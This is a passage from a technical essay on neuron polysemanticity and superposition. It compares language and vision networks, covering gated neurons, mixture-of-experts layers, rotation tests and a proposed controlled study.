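Making the layers 32 times as wide raised accuracy by about 10 points, and limiting the number of active neurons added another 20. This is the clearest evidence that architecture can change how interpretable neurons are within a single modality. The model with the limit predicted text about as well as the one without it that had 1,024 neurons per layer, so its neurons weren't easier to interpret simply because it was a worse model with less to represent.

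SoLU also raised interpretability, but it left weak activations that later layers could recover. The layer here prevents this by setting every neuron outside the top eight to exactly zero. Korznikov and colleagues also examined 20 random neurons across several levels of activation and found one specific concept for each, such as loud noises or the moral at the end of a story.

They then trained an ordinary dense layer to imitate a sparse one, and found that each dense neuron mixed about 150 of the sparse neurons. These may not be 150 unrelated meanings, since some sparse neurons may respond to similar things. Children's stories also need far fewer features than general web text, so eight active neurons might not produce such clean results in a larger model.

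Width had a smaller effect in image models. In the study of 835 models, the automatic score rose with a layer's width relative to the rest of its network, but only by a few hundredths. Zimmermann and colleagues warn that wider layers may also differ in other ways, such as depth.

### Gated neurons

InceptionV1 uses ReLU, and many earlier language models used GeLU. Both functions take a single number, the match between the layer's input and the neuron's weights. Newer language models mostly use gated neurons, which have two sets of input weights. As *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) defines it, the version used in Llama and OLMo is

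activation = Swish(x_gate) × x_in

where x_gate and x_in are the matches with the two sets of weights. Swish is a smooth function that is close to zero for very negative inputs and close to the input itself for large positive ones. Gemma uses GeLU in its place.

Multiplying the gate by x_in could make neurons less polysemantic, because a neuron can then respond only when two conditions both hold. If each condition holds at one position in ten and they are independent, both hold at only one in a hundred. But the multiplication also lets a neuron have a second meaning, since x_in can be negative. Suppose the gate gives 5 in sports reports, and x_in is 4 for players' names and −4 for dates. The neuron then outputs about 20 for names in sports reports, about −20 for dates in sports reports, and almost nothing elsewhere. A researcher who looks only at the highest activations would see the players'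 names and miss the dates. ReLU neurons can't use the sign in this way, because their output is never negative.

Human ratings don't show which effect is larger. Raters judged somewhat fewer neurons interpretable in Gemma-2-2B, which has gated neurons, than in the ordinary ungated models of the SoLU experiment. But the two studies used different raters and rules, and neither had people rate strongly negative activations. To isolate the effect of gating, researchers would have to train two models that differ only in whether their neurons are gated, and examine both positive and negative activations.

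### Mixtures of experts

Many large language models now split each MLP layer into smaller networks, called experts, and a router activates only a few of them for each token. Two features that go to different experts can't interfere, so this design could reduce the need for superposition.

Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, tested this by adding a router to the basic network of *Toy Models of Superposition*. They compared a dense network that stored 100 features in 20 dimensions with networks that divided the 20 dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts. The dense network represented the most features per dimension, and the number fell as they added experts. The dense network also reconstructed its input more accurately, but the gap narrowed with more experts. These networks have linear bottlenecks rather than neurons, and Chaudhari and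 colleagues say that by "monosemantic" they mean less superposition, not alignment with neurons.

In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) studied neurons in 12 language models, some dense and some mixture-of-experts. Following Gurnee and colleagues, they trained simple classifiers to detect each of 58 concepts from at most k neurons. With k = 1, classifiers using the best single neuron were often almost perfect in mixture-of-experts models and often much worse in dense ones. A mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion parameters, 1 billion of them active, did better than a dense 7-billion-parameter model from the same family, so total size doesn't explain the result. The advantage was largest in models that use the smallest fraction of their experts per token.

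The method favours expert models in several ways, however:

- For each concept, Herbst and colleagues kept the best layer of a dense model but the best single expert of an expert model. With 16 layers of 64 experts, that is the best of 1,024 candidates, compared with the best of 32 for a dense model with 32 layers.
- They tested each expert only on tokens that the router had sent to it. If the router spreads a concept over five experts, a neuron that detects it in one of them can still get a perfect score.
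- Models that use a smaller fraction of their experts usually have more experts to choose from. Mixtral has 8 per layer and uses a quarter of them, while Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 and uses about 6%. The trend with sparser routing could therefore come partly from the larger number of candidates.

A neuron that recognises one concept can also have other meanings, as the "prime factors" neuron showed. Experts probably make neurons somewhat less polysemantic, since the toy network results also suggest this, but we can't determine from this experiment by how much.

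### Experts with a single neuron

Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, shrinks each expert to one neuron and removes its nonlinearity. For an input vector z, the layer's output is

Σ gᵢ (uᵢ·z) vᵢ

where uᵢ and vᵢ are the input and output weights of neuron i. The gate sets gᵢ to zero for all but eight neurons. (The full layer adds up several such sums.) In the largest models, less than 0.1% of the layer's parameters are active for any token.

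A linear neuron has no threshold of its own, so it would respond at least weakly to almost every input, and any selectivity has to come from the gate. The gate is also a reason for features to align with neurons, because it switches neurons on and off individually, so rotating the coordinates would change what the layer computes.

To save computation when selecting from a million neurons, the gate calculates two lists of 1,000 scores instead of a separate score for each neuron, and gives each neuron a different pair, one from each list. Neurons that share a score will tend to be active in related contexts, which could limit how freely the network can assign features to them.

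The design doesn't seem to reduce performance. With the same amount of compute, the models predicted text about as well as or better than models with ordinary, gated or expert layers. Adding a nonlinearity raised their perplexity (a measure of prediction error) from 18.2 to between 20.6 and 21.1.

To study interpretability in a four-layer model trained on children's stories, Schug compared which neurons the gate selected at different positions in the text. The selections for "he" and "she" were similar, as were those for "dog" and other animals, and those for characters' names formed a group. For some words, such as "wore", even the words with the most similar selections had no apparent connection in meaning. Replacing the selection at one noun with that of another moved the model's predictions moderately towards the second noun's usual adjective.

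These results concern combinations of neurons. A group of eight could identify an animal even if each neuron also took part in many unrelated groups, just as three polysemantic neurons together identified "social security" in Gurnee and colleagues' work. The study doesn't score single neurons for polysemanticity, so it isn't yet evidence that they are monosemantic. The architecture would be a good place to test that.

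### The residual stream

The residual stream can also affect how polysemantic a transformer's MLP neurons are. A neuron in InceptionV1 takes input directly from neurons in earlier layers, whereas an MLP neuron takes input from the residual stream. The stream usually has fewer dimensions than the MLP layer has neurons, and it probably holds many features in overlapping directions. If the direction for "Korean text" overlaps by 0.1 with the one for "legal language", a neuron that responds to legal language will also respond faintly to Korean, unless its bias or nonlinearity removes the signal. Some of a neuron's weak extra meanings could therefore come from overlap in the stream rather than from the neuron's own weights.

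ResNets also add each block's output to a running sum, but they normally apply ReLU after the addition, so the sum keeps a privileged basis. However, *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a neuron in ResNet-50's next-to-last layer that responds to both lipstick and wild boars, so a privileged basis does not guarantee that each neuron has a single meaning.

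### Training objective

A network's training objective determines which features are worth representing. A classifier with 1,000 categories can ignore anything that doesn't help to tell them apart, while a model that predicts text benefits from almost any clue about the next word. In the toy models, the least important features are not represented. Training a model to predict text could make more features important enough to represent, which would lead to more sharing of neurons even if image and text features were equally rare.

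The CLIP models provide a partial test of the training objective's effect, since they learned to match images with captions. People understood their units about as well as those of ordinary classifiers. However, CLIP's later layers were clearly easier to understand than its early ones, a pattern that was much weaker in the same architectures trained on ImageNet. CLIP also trained on 400 million images, compared with about 1 million for the ImageNet models, so we can't attribute the pattern to the objective alone.

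Two image models with the same architecture, data and objective can still differ in interpretability if one has trained for longer. Zimmermann and colleagues followed a ResNet-50 through 100 passes over ImageNet. Its average interpretability score rose to about 0.93 after the first pass, then declined while accuracy kept improving. They suggest that the network first learns simple detectors for colours and shapes, and later replaces them with more complex ones that people find harder to recognise.

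All 835 vision models had at least some final training on ImageNet classification, whereas the language models were trained to predict the next token. These comparisons therefore don't test the training objective that matters most for the 2022 claim. An image model trained only to predict the next patch of a picture would be a much closer match to the language models.

### How large these effects are

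The 2022 claim did not quantify the gap between language and image models, so these effects can't be compared with it directly. The closest comparison is between the automatic image score and the test of Korznikov and colleagues, since chance is 50% on both. Image models averaged between 80% and 91%, and the widest language model without a limit on active neurons scored 66.7%. At face value, the image models are ahead by 13 to 24 points. Limiting the number of active neurons raised the language model's score by 20 points, to the middle of the image models' range.

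The measured gap between language and vision models is probably larger than the real one, because the text test is harder. It requires a written description that works on new examples, including ones with weaker activations, while the image test compares pictures directly and uses only those with the most extreme activations. In the human version of the image test, accuracy fell sharply when the pictures had less extreme activations. Even if the whole gap were real, it would be about as large as the effect of a single change to the MLP layers.

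The choice of image model also affects the comparison. Replacing GoogLeNet with the lowest-scoring of the 835 models would lower the image score by 11 points, nearly half of the largest gap.

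## What a measured difference would show

Suppose a fair comparison finds that 50% of the neurons in a language transformer are polysemantic, compared with 30% in an image CNN. This would confirm the 2022 claim for those two networks, but it wouldn't show that the language model represents more features than it has neurons, or that text caused the difference.

### Two features on two neurons

Take a layer with two neurons and two features, A and B, with strengths a and b. Feature A lies along (1, 1)/√2 and feature B along (1, −1)/√2, so the activations are

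neuron 1 = (a + b)/√2 and neuron 2 = (a − b)/√2

| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Only A, at strength 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Only B, at strength 1 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| Both, at strength 1 | 1.41 | 0 |

Both neurons respond to both features, so 100% of the layer is polysemantic. But the two features' directions are perpendicular, so the features don't interfere with each other. Adding the activations and dividing by √2 gives exactly a, and subtracting them and dividing by √2 gives exactly b. The layer also has no more features than neurons, so this isn't superposition.

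By contrast, Gurnee and colleagues describe a toy layer of 100 neurons. Each neuron represents two features that no other neuron represents, one of Python code and one of romance novels. Every neuron again has two meanings, but this layer represents 200 features in 100 dimensions. The two layers have the same share of polysemantic neurons and the same number of meanings per neuron, but only the second uses superposition.

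*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* attributes polysemanticity in general to the freedom to change coordinates. That probably goes too far for layers with ReLU neurons. Their outputs can't be negative, so neuron 2 could never output −0.71. Two directions without negative entries are perpendicular only if no neuron has a nonzero entry in both, so a pure rotation can't make ReLU neurons share features. Directions that aren't perpendicular can, even when there are no more features than neurons. If A lies along (1, ½) and B along (½, 1), both neurons respond to both features, and (4 × neuron 1 − 2 × neuron 2)/3 still gives exactly a.

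Neither the last example nor the rotated one is superposition under the definition used so far, which requires more features than dimensions. Shi and colleagues instead count overlapping directions as superposition whenever a decoder can read the features back, even if there are no more features than neurons. Under their definition, the last example qualifies but the rotated one doesn't.

Researchers can test how well features line up with neurons by rotating a layer. Bau, Zhou and colleagues did this in *Network Dissection* (2017) with the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image CNN. They counted how many distinct visual concepts, out of about 1,200, matched the strongest activations of at least one unit. A random rotation lowered the count by 80%, even though it destroys no information, since the next layer could undo it. AlexNet's features are therefore far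 from randomly rotated relative to its neurons, though they could be slightly rotated.

The result is different where no activation function follows. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) reports that rotation did not reduce the number of interpretable units at such points in a modified ResNet-50 and in ConvNeXt. Likewise, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) found the coordinates of the residual stream no more interpretable than random directions. A study that compared an image network after a ReLU with a language model's residual stream would probably find a large gap for this reason alone.

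Training techniques may also rotate features. Adding batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's activations during training, clearly lowered the number of concept detectors in AlexNet, while accuracy rose slightly. Bau and colleagues suspect that batch normalisation lets the network rotate its axes more easily. If so, a common technique can make neurons more polysemantic without adding any features.

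### Features that are not directions

A neuron can also look polysemantic because it computes an intermediate step. For example, a network can multiply two numbers by using

xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4

and approximating each square with several ReLU neurons. A neuron that helps with the first square may fire when x is large and also when y is large. Someone who varied x and y separately would call it polysemantic, although the layer handles only two quantities.

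We could reply that x + y is the neuron's real feature, and that people don't think in those terms. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) similarly argues that a concept doesn't have to be interpretable to humans. A neuron that fires on ice, fog and drunk drivers might be tracking a single quantity, how dangerous a road is. A measured difference in polysemanticity between language and vision models could then partly reflect how many of each network's concepts people have names for.

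Different strengths of activation may also mean different things. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) found that, for most polysemantic neurons in GPT-2, different concepts occupied different activation ranges, with limited overlap. If a neuron gives about 1 for sports and about 3 for cooking, a later layer can recognise sports only by checking for a middle value, which no weighted sum with a single threshold can do. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) warns more generally that assuming linearity gives only a partial understanding of nonlinear networks.

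The hardest case to recognise would be a compositional code. Suppose three neurons represent eight animals as on-off patterns from 000 to 111. Each neuron fires for four of the animals, and the network stores three yes-or-no digits rather than eight separate features. A simple classifier can still identify each animal, so the code would look like superposition of eight features in three neurons. For instance, the animal with the code 101 is the only one for which neuron 1 − neuron 2 + neuron 3 is above 1.5.

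Presenting two animals at once is one way to tell the two apart. If the network stores them along nearly perpendicular directions, both should remain readable. With the on-off code, 001 and 010 together would give 011, which stands for a third animal. Researchers would have to try many pairs, because features stored in opposite directions also cancel.

### Measuring superposition itself

To show that a gap comes from superposition, researchers would need to measure how many features each layer holds. Shi and colleagues propose the packing degree, which is the largest number of overlapping features that one decoder can recover to within a stated error, divided by the number of dimensions. The layer with Python and romance novels has a packing degree of 2 if the two kinds of feature rarely occur together and the decoder can tell them apart. Rotation alone can't raise the packing degree above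 1.

The packing degree depends on the decoder and the permitted error. In the earlier example of two rare features in one dimension, the degree is 2 with a ReLU decoder, but 0 with a linear decoder unless the permitted error is at least half of each feature's variance. A comparison of text and images would therefore need the same type of decoder and the same permitted error for both.

Nobody has a complete list of features, but a partial list can be enough to show that the packing degree is above 1. If researchers could read back 5,000 separate labelled properties from 3,072 neurons, the packing degree would be at least 1.6. The properties must not be combinations of one another, since "dog", "cat" and "dog or cat" count as only two features.

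A difference in polysemanticity between language and vision models shouldn't count as confirmation of the theory of superposition unless someone has measured how much of it superposition causes. Elhage and colleagues wrote that the best validation of their theory was whether its predictions agree with what people observe about polysemantic neurons. But rotation, accidental sharing and unfamiliar concepts can also produce such neurons, and Shi and colleagues report that nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained network.

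### Separating architecture from input

A comparison of an image CNN with a language transformer changes the architecture and the input at the same time. To separate them, researchers need the other two combinations as well. The percentages in this table are invented:

| Share of polysemantic neurons | Images | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 30% | 36% |
| Transformer | 45% | 50% |

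The gap between the image CNN and the language transformer is 20 points. If we change the architecture first, the share rises from 30% to 45%, and changing the modality then raises it to 50%, so architecture accounts for 15 points and modality for 5. If we change the modality first, it accounts for 6 points and architecture for 14. The order makes little difference here because the two effects are nearly additive.

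The separate effects of the two changes might not sum to the total gap. If the convolutional network on text were also at 45%, either change alone would add 15 points, and the other would then add only 5. We could not then say how much of the gap was due to each change.

Comparing only the original two networks doesn't show how much of the gap between them comes from modality. If the figures were 35% for the image transformer and 45% for the convolutional network on text, the gap between the original two would still be 20 points, but modality would account for most of it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) notes that the vast majority of work has covered just three families of models, which are image CNNs, BERT-based text models and GPT-based text models. There is much less evidence for the other two cells of the table, image transformers and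 convolutional networks on text.

In *Discovery of Natural Language Concepts in Individual Units of CNNs* (2019), Na, Choe and colleagues studied the units of convolutional networks that translate or classify text. They took the ten sentences that activated each unit most and broke them into words, phrases and parts of words. They then repeated each piece until it was as long as an average sentence, and kept the three that activated the unit most. One unit responded to "legal", "law" and "legislative", and another to "sure", "know" and "aware".

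These units look monosemantic, but they are selected examples, and the researchers fixed the number of concepts per unit at three. *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification* (2018) looked beyond the strongest activations and found that a single filter often specialises in several distinct classes of phrases. Neither study gives a share of polysemantic neurons that could go in the table.

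### A study that could fill in the table

All four networks should have the same training objective. Bau and colleagues compared versions of AlexNet trained on different tasks and found that those trained without labels, for example to colour in pictures, had many texture detectors but few object detectors. To match the objective, researchers could convert each image patch into a code from a fixed set the same size as the text vocabulary. Every network would then learn to predict the next code or token with the same loss. However, the conversion would do some of the visual processing before the network starts.

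Researchers could match the sizes of the transformer and the CNN almost exactly by replacing attention with a convolution and keeping the MLP layers' width, activation function and normalisation the same. If the residual stream has d entries, a standard attention layer has about 4d² weights. A convolution that combines four neighbouring positions, with d inputs and d outputs, also has 4d². This CNN would have a residual stream, unlike InceptionV1, so the comparison would isolate the effect of attention. Testing the effect of the residual stream would require a third architecture.

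A fair comparison would need to match the models' width as well as their parameter count. Shi and colleagues report that Kong and colleagues (2026) split neurons into sparser ones while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed. On logical tasks, this lowered polysemanticity scores and improved accuracy. In AlexNet, tripling the last convolutional layer to 768 units produced many more concept detectors, while the network's accuracy stayed about the same.

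The study would also need several training runs per network and many neurons. Suppose the share of polysemantic neurons varies between random seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points. With one run per network, the standard error of the difference is 2.8 points, so a 5-point difference could be chance. With five runs each, the standard error falls to 1.3 points. Sampling neurons adds further error. With 60 neurons per network, as in the SoLU experiment, the standard error of the difference between 45% and 50% is about 9 points. Sampling about 800 neurons per network would reduce it to 2.5 points.

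The measurement itself needs at least four safeguards:

- **Random baselines.** Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models with random weights. In many settings, the latents got explanation scores similar to those from trained models, although they tended to respond to only one or a few particular tokens. *SAEBench* (2025) also found only slightly higher explanation scores for a trained model, but a clear advantage on tests with labelled concepts. If repeated tokens help to produce the high scores, untrained image networks may score lower, since image patches rarely repeat exactly. Each trained network should therefore be compared with its own untrained version.
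- **Whole activation ranges.** La Rosa and colleagues divided each neuron's activations into five ranges. One neuron in a ResNet-18 responded to windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges, while another responded to streets in increasingly specific settings. The activation function also changes what a range means. With ReLU, the lowest range was unspecific for 93% of units, while in a network without ReLU the middle range was unspecific for 95%.
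- **Comparable levels of detail.** A neuron that fires on beagles and poodles has one meaning if the labels stop at "dog" and two if they include breeds. Researchers could sort images and text by the same hierarchy of concepts, then check whether the gap survives when they move up or down a level.
- **Artificial mixtures.** Researchers could add together the activations of two apparently monosemantic neurons and check how often the method detects both meanings. Suppose it detects 90% of such mixtures for images and 60% for text, with no false alarms. Measured shares of 45% for images and 36% for text would then correspond to true shares of 50% and 60%, which reverses the ranking.

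CLIP's two encoders would be a cheaper natural test, but they are less well matched.

### Which explanation each result would support

| Result | Explanation that gains |
|---|---|
| Transformers are more polysemantic on both images and text | Architecture |
| Text networks are more polysemantic in both architectures | Something about text, possibly rarer features |
| Only the transformer trained on text is highly polysemantic | A combination of architecture and input |
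| Ordinary models show a gap, but models of equal size don't | Scale |
| Untrained networks show the same gap | The data or the measuring method |
| The gap appears with one score but not with others | The measuring method |
| Rotating the neurons doesn't change their scores | Features that don't line up with neurons |
| The packing degree is also higher for text | Superposition |

Several of these could be true at once. Scores also agree less often than we might hope. GoogLeNet had the highest average score among the 835 image models that Zimmermann and colleagues evaluated, but Bau and colleagues found fewer concept detectors in it than in ResNet and VGG.

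If text networks were more polysemantic in both architectures, rare features would still be only one possible explanation. Researchers could test it by training the same language model on collections of text that differ in how often the same topics and phrases occur. If the share of polysemantic neurons fell when those topics and phrases were more common, the case for this explanation would be much stronger. Na and colleagues found some related evidence in a convolutional network that classifies news articles, a correlation of 0.73 between how often a concept appears in the training text and how many units respond to it. But this result compares concepts within one text network, so it isn't evidence about images.

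Widening the layers would be a weaker test, because extra width should reduce both accidental sharing and sharing caused by a shortage of neurons.

### Carrying methods from one modality to the other

A gap would matter most for methods that interpret one neuron at a time. A connection between two neurons is easy to interpret only if both are monosemantic. If polysemantic neurons are spread at random, 49% of connections meet this condition when 30% of neurons are polysemantic, but only 25% do when half are. For chains of five neurons, the figures fall to 17% and 3%. The approach that worked on InceptionV1 could therefore fail on a language model even if the two networks differed only moderately.

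Methods that look for directions don't depend on monosemantic neurons, which is the best argument that they should transfer. Shi and colleagues document uses of sparse autoencoders on images, brain recordings, gene activity and fluid simulations. Sharkey and colleagues report that some methods developed for transformers or CNNs work on state space models, an alternative architecture for text. If the gap is moderate, researchers might only have to change the dictionary size or the number of active latents.

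The cause of the gap would also affect which methods to try. If most of the gap came from architecture, as in the invented table, methods developed for language transformers might work better on vision transformers than methods developed for InceptionV1 do.

The case for adapting methods rests partly on evidence that a method can transfer well for detecting a concept but need changes before it can remove one. Shi and colleagues describe a study of image generators by Cassano and colleagues (2026) in which SAE latents correctly located an unwanted concept. Removing the concept by multiplying those latents by a negative number left visible flaws in 43% to 61% of the images, compared with 1% or 2% normally. With one method, using the latents only to find the affected patches and then replacing those patches cut the rate from 57% to 16%.

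Another argument concerns the shape of features. Fel and colleagues (2026), also in the survey, found that groups of directions described concepts in vision models better than single directions did. A standard SAE assigns one direction to each latent, so it might split one visual concept across many latents.

Both problems also occur in language models. Steering a language model more strongly with a concept makes it worse at following instructions, and some language models represent the days of the week as a circle, which takes at least two dimensions. These examples show that the methods need improvement, but not that vision models need different ones.

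A method may also transfer to a network where there is little to find. In a transformer that forecasts time series, Yıldırım (2026) found that enlarging the SAE's dictionary changed performance by only 0.2% on average and left much of the dictionary unused, and concluded that the model didn't need superposition to forecast well. The result covers one layer of one model, but it is a reason to measure how many features a new kind of network represents before assuming that it needs a dictionary as large as a language model's.
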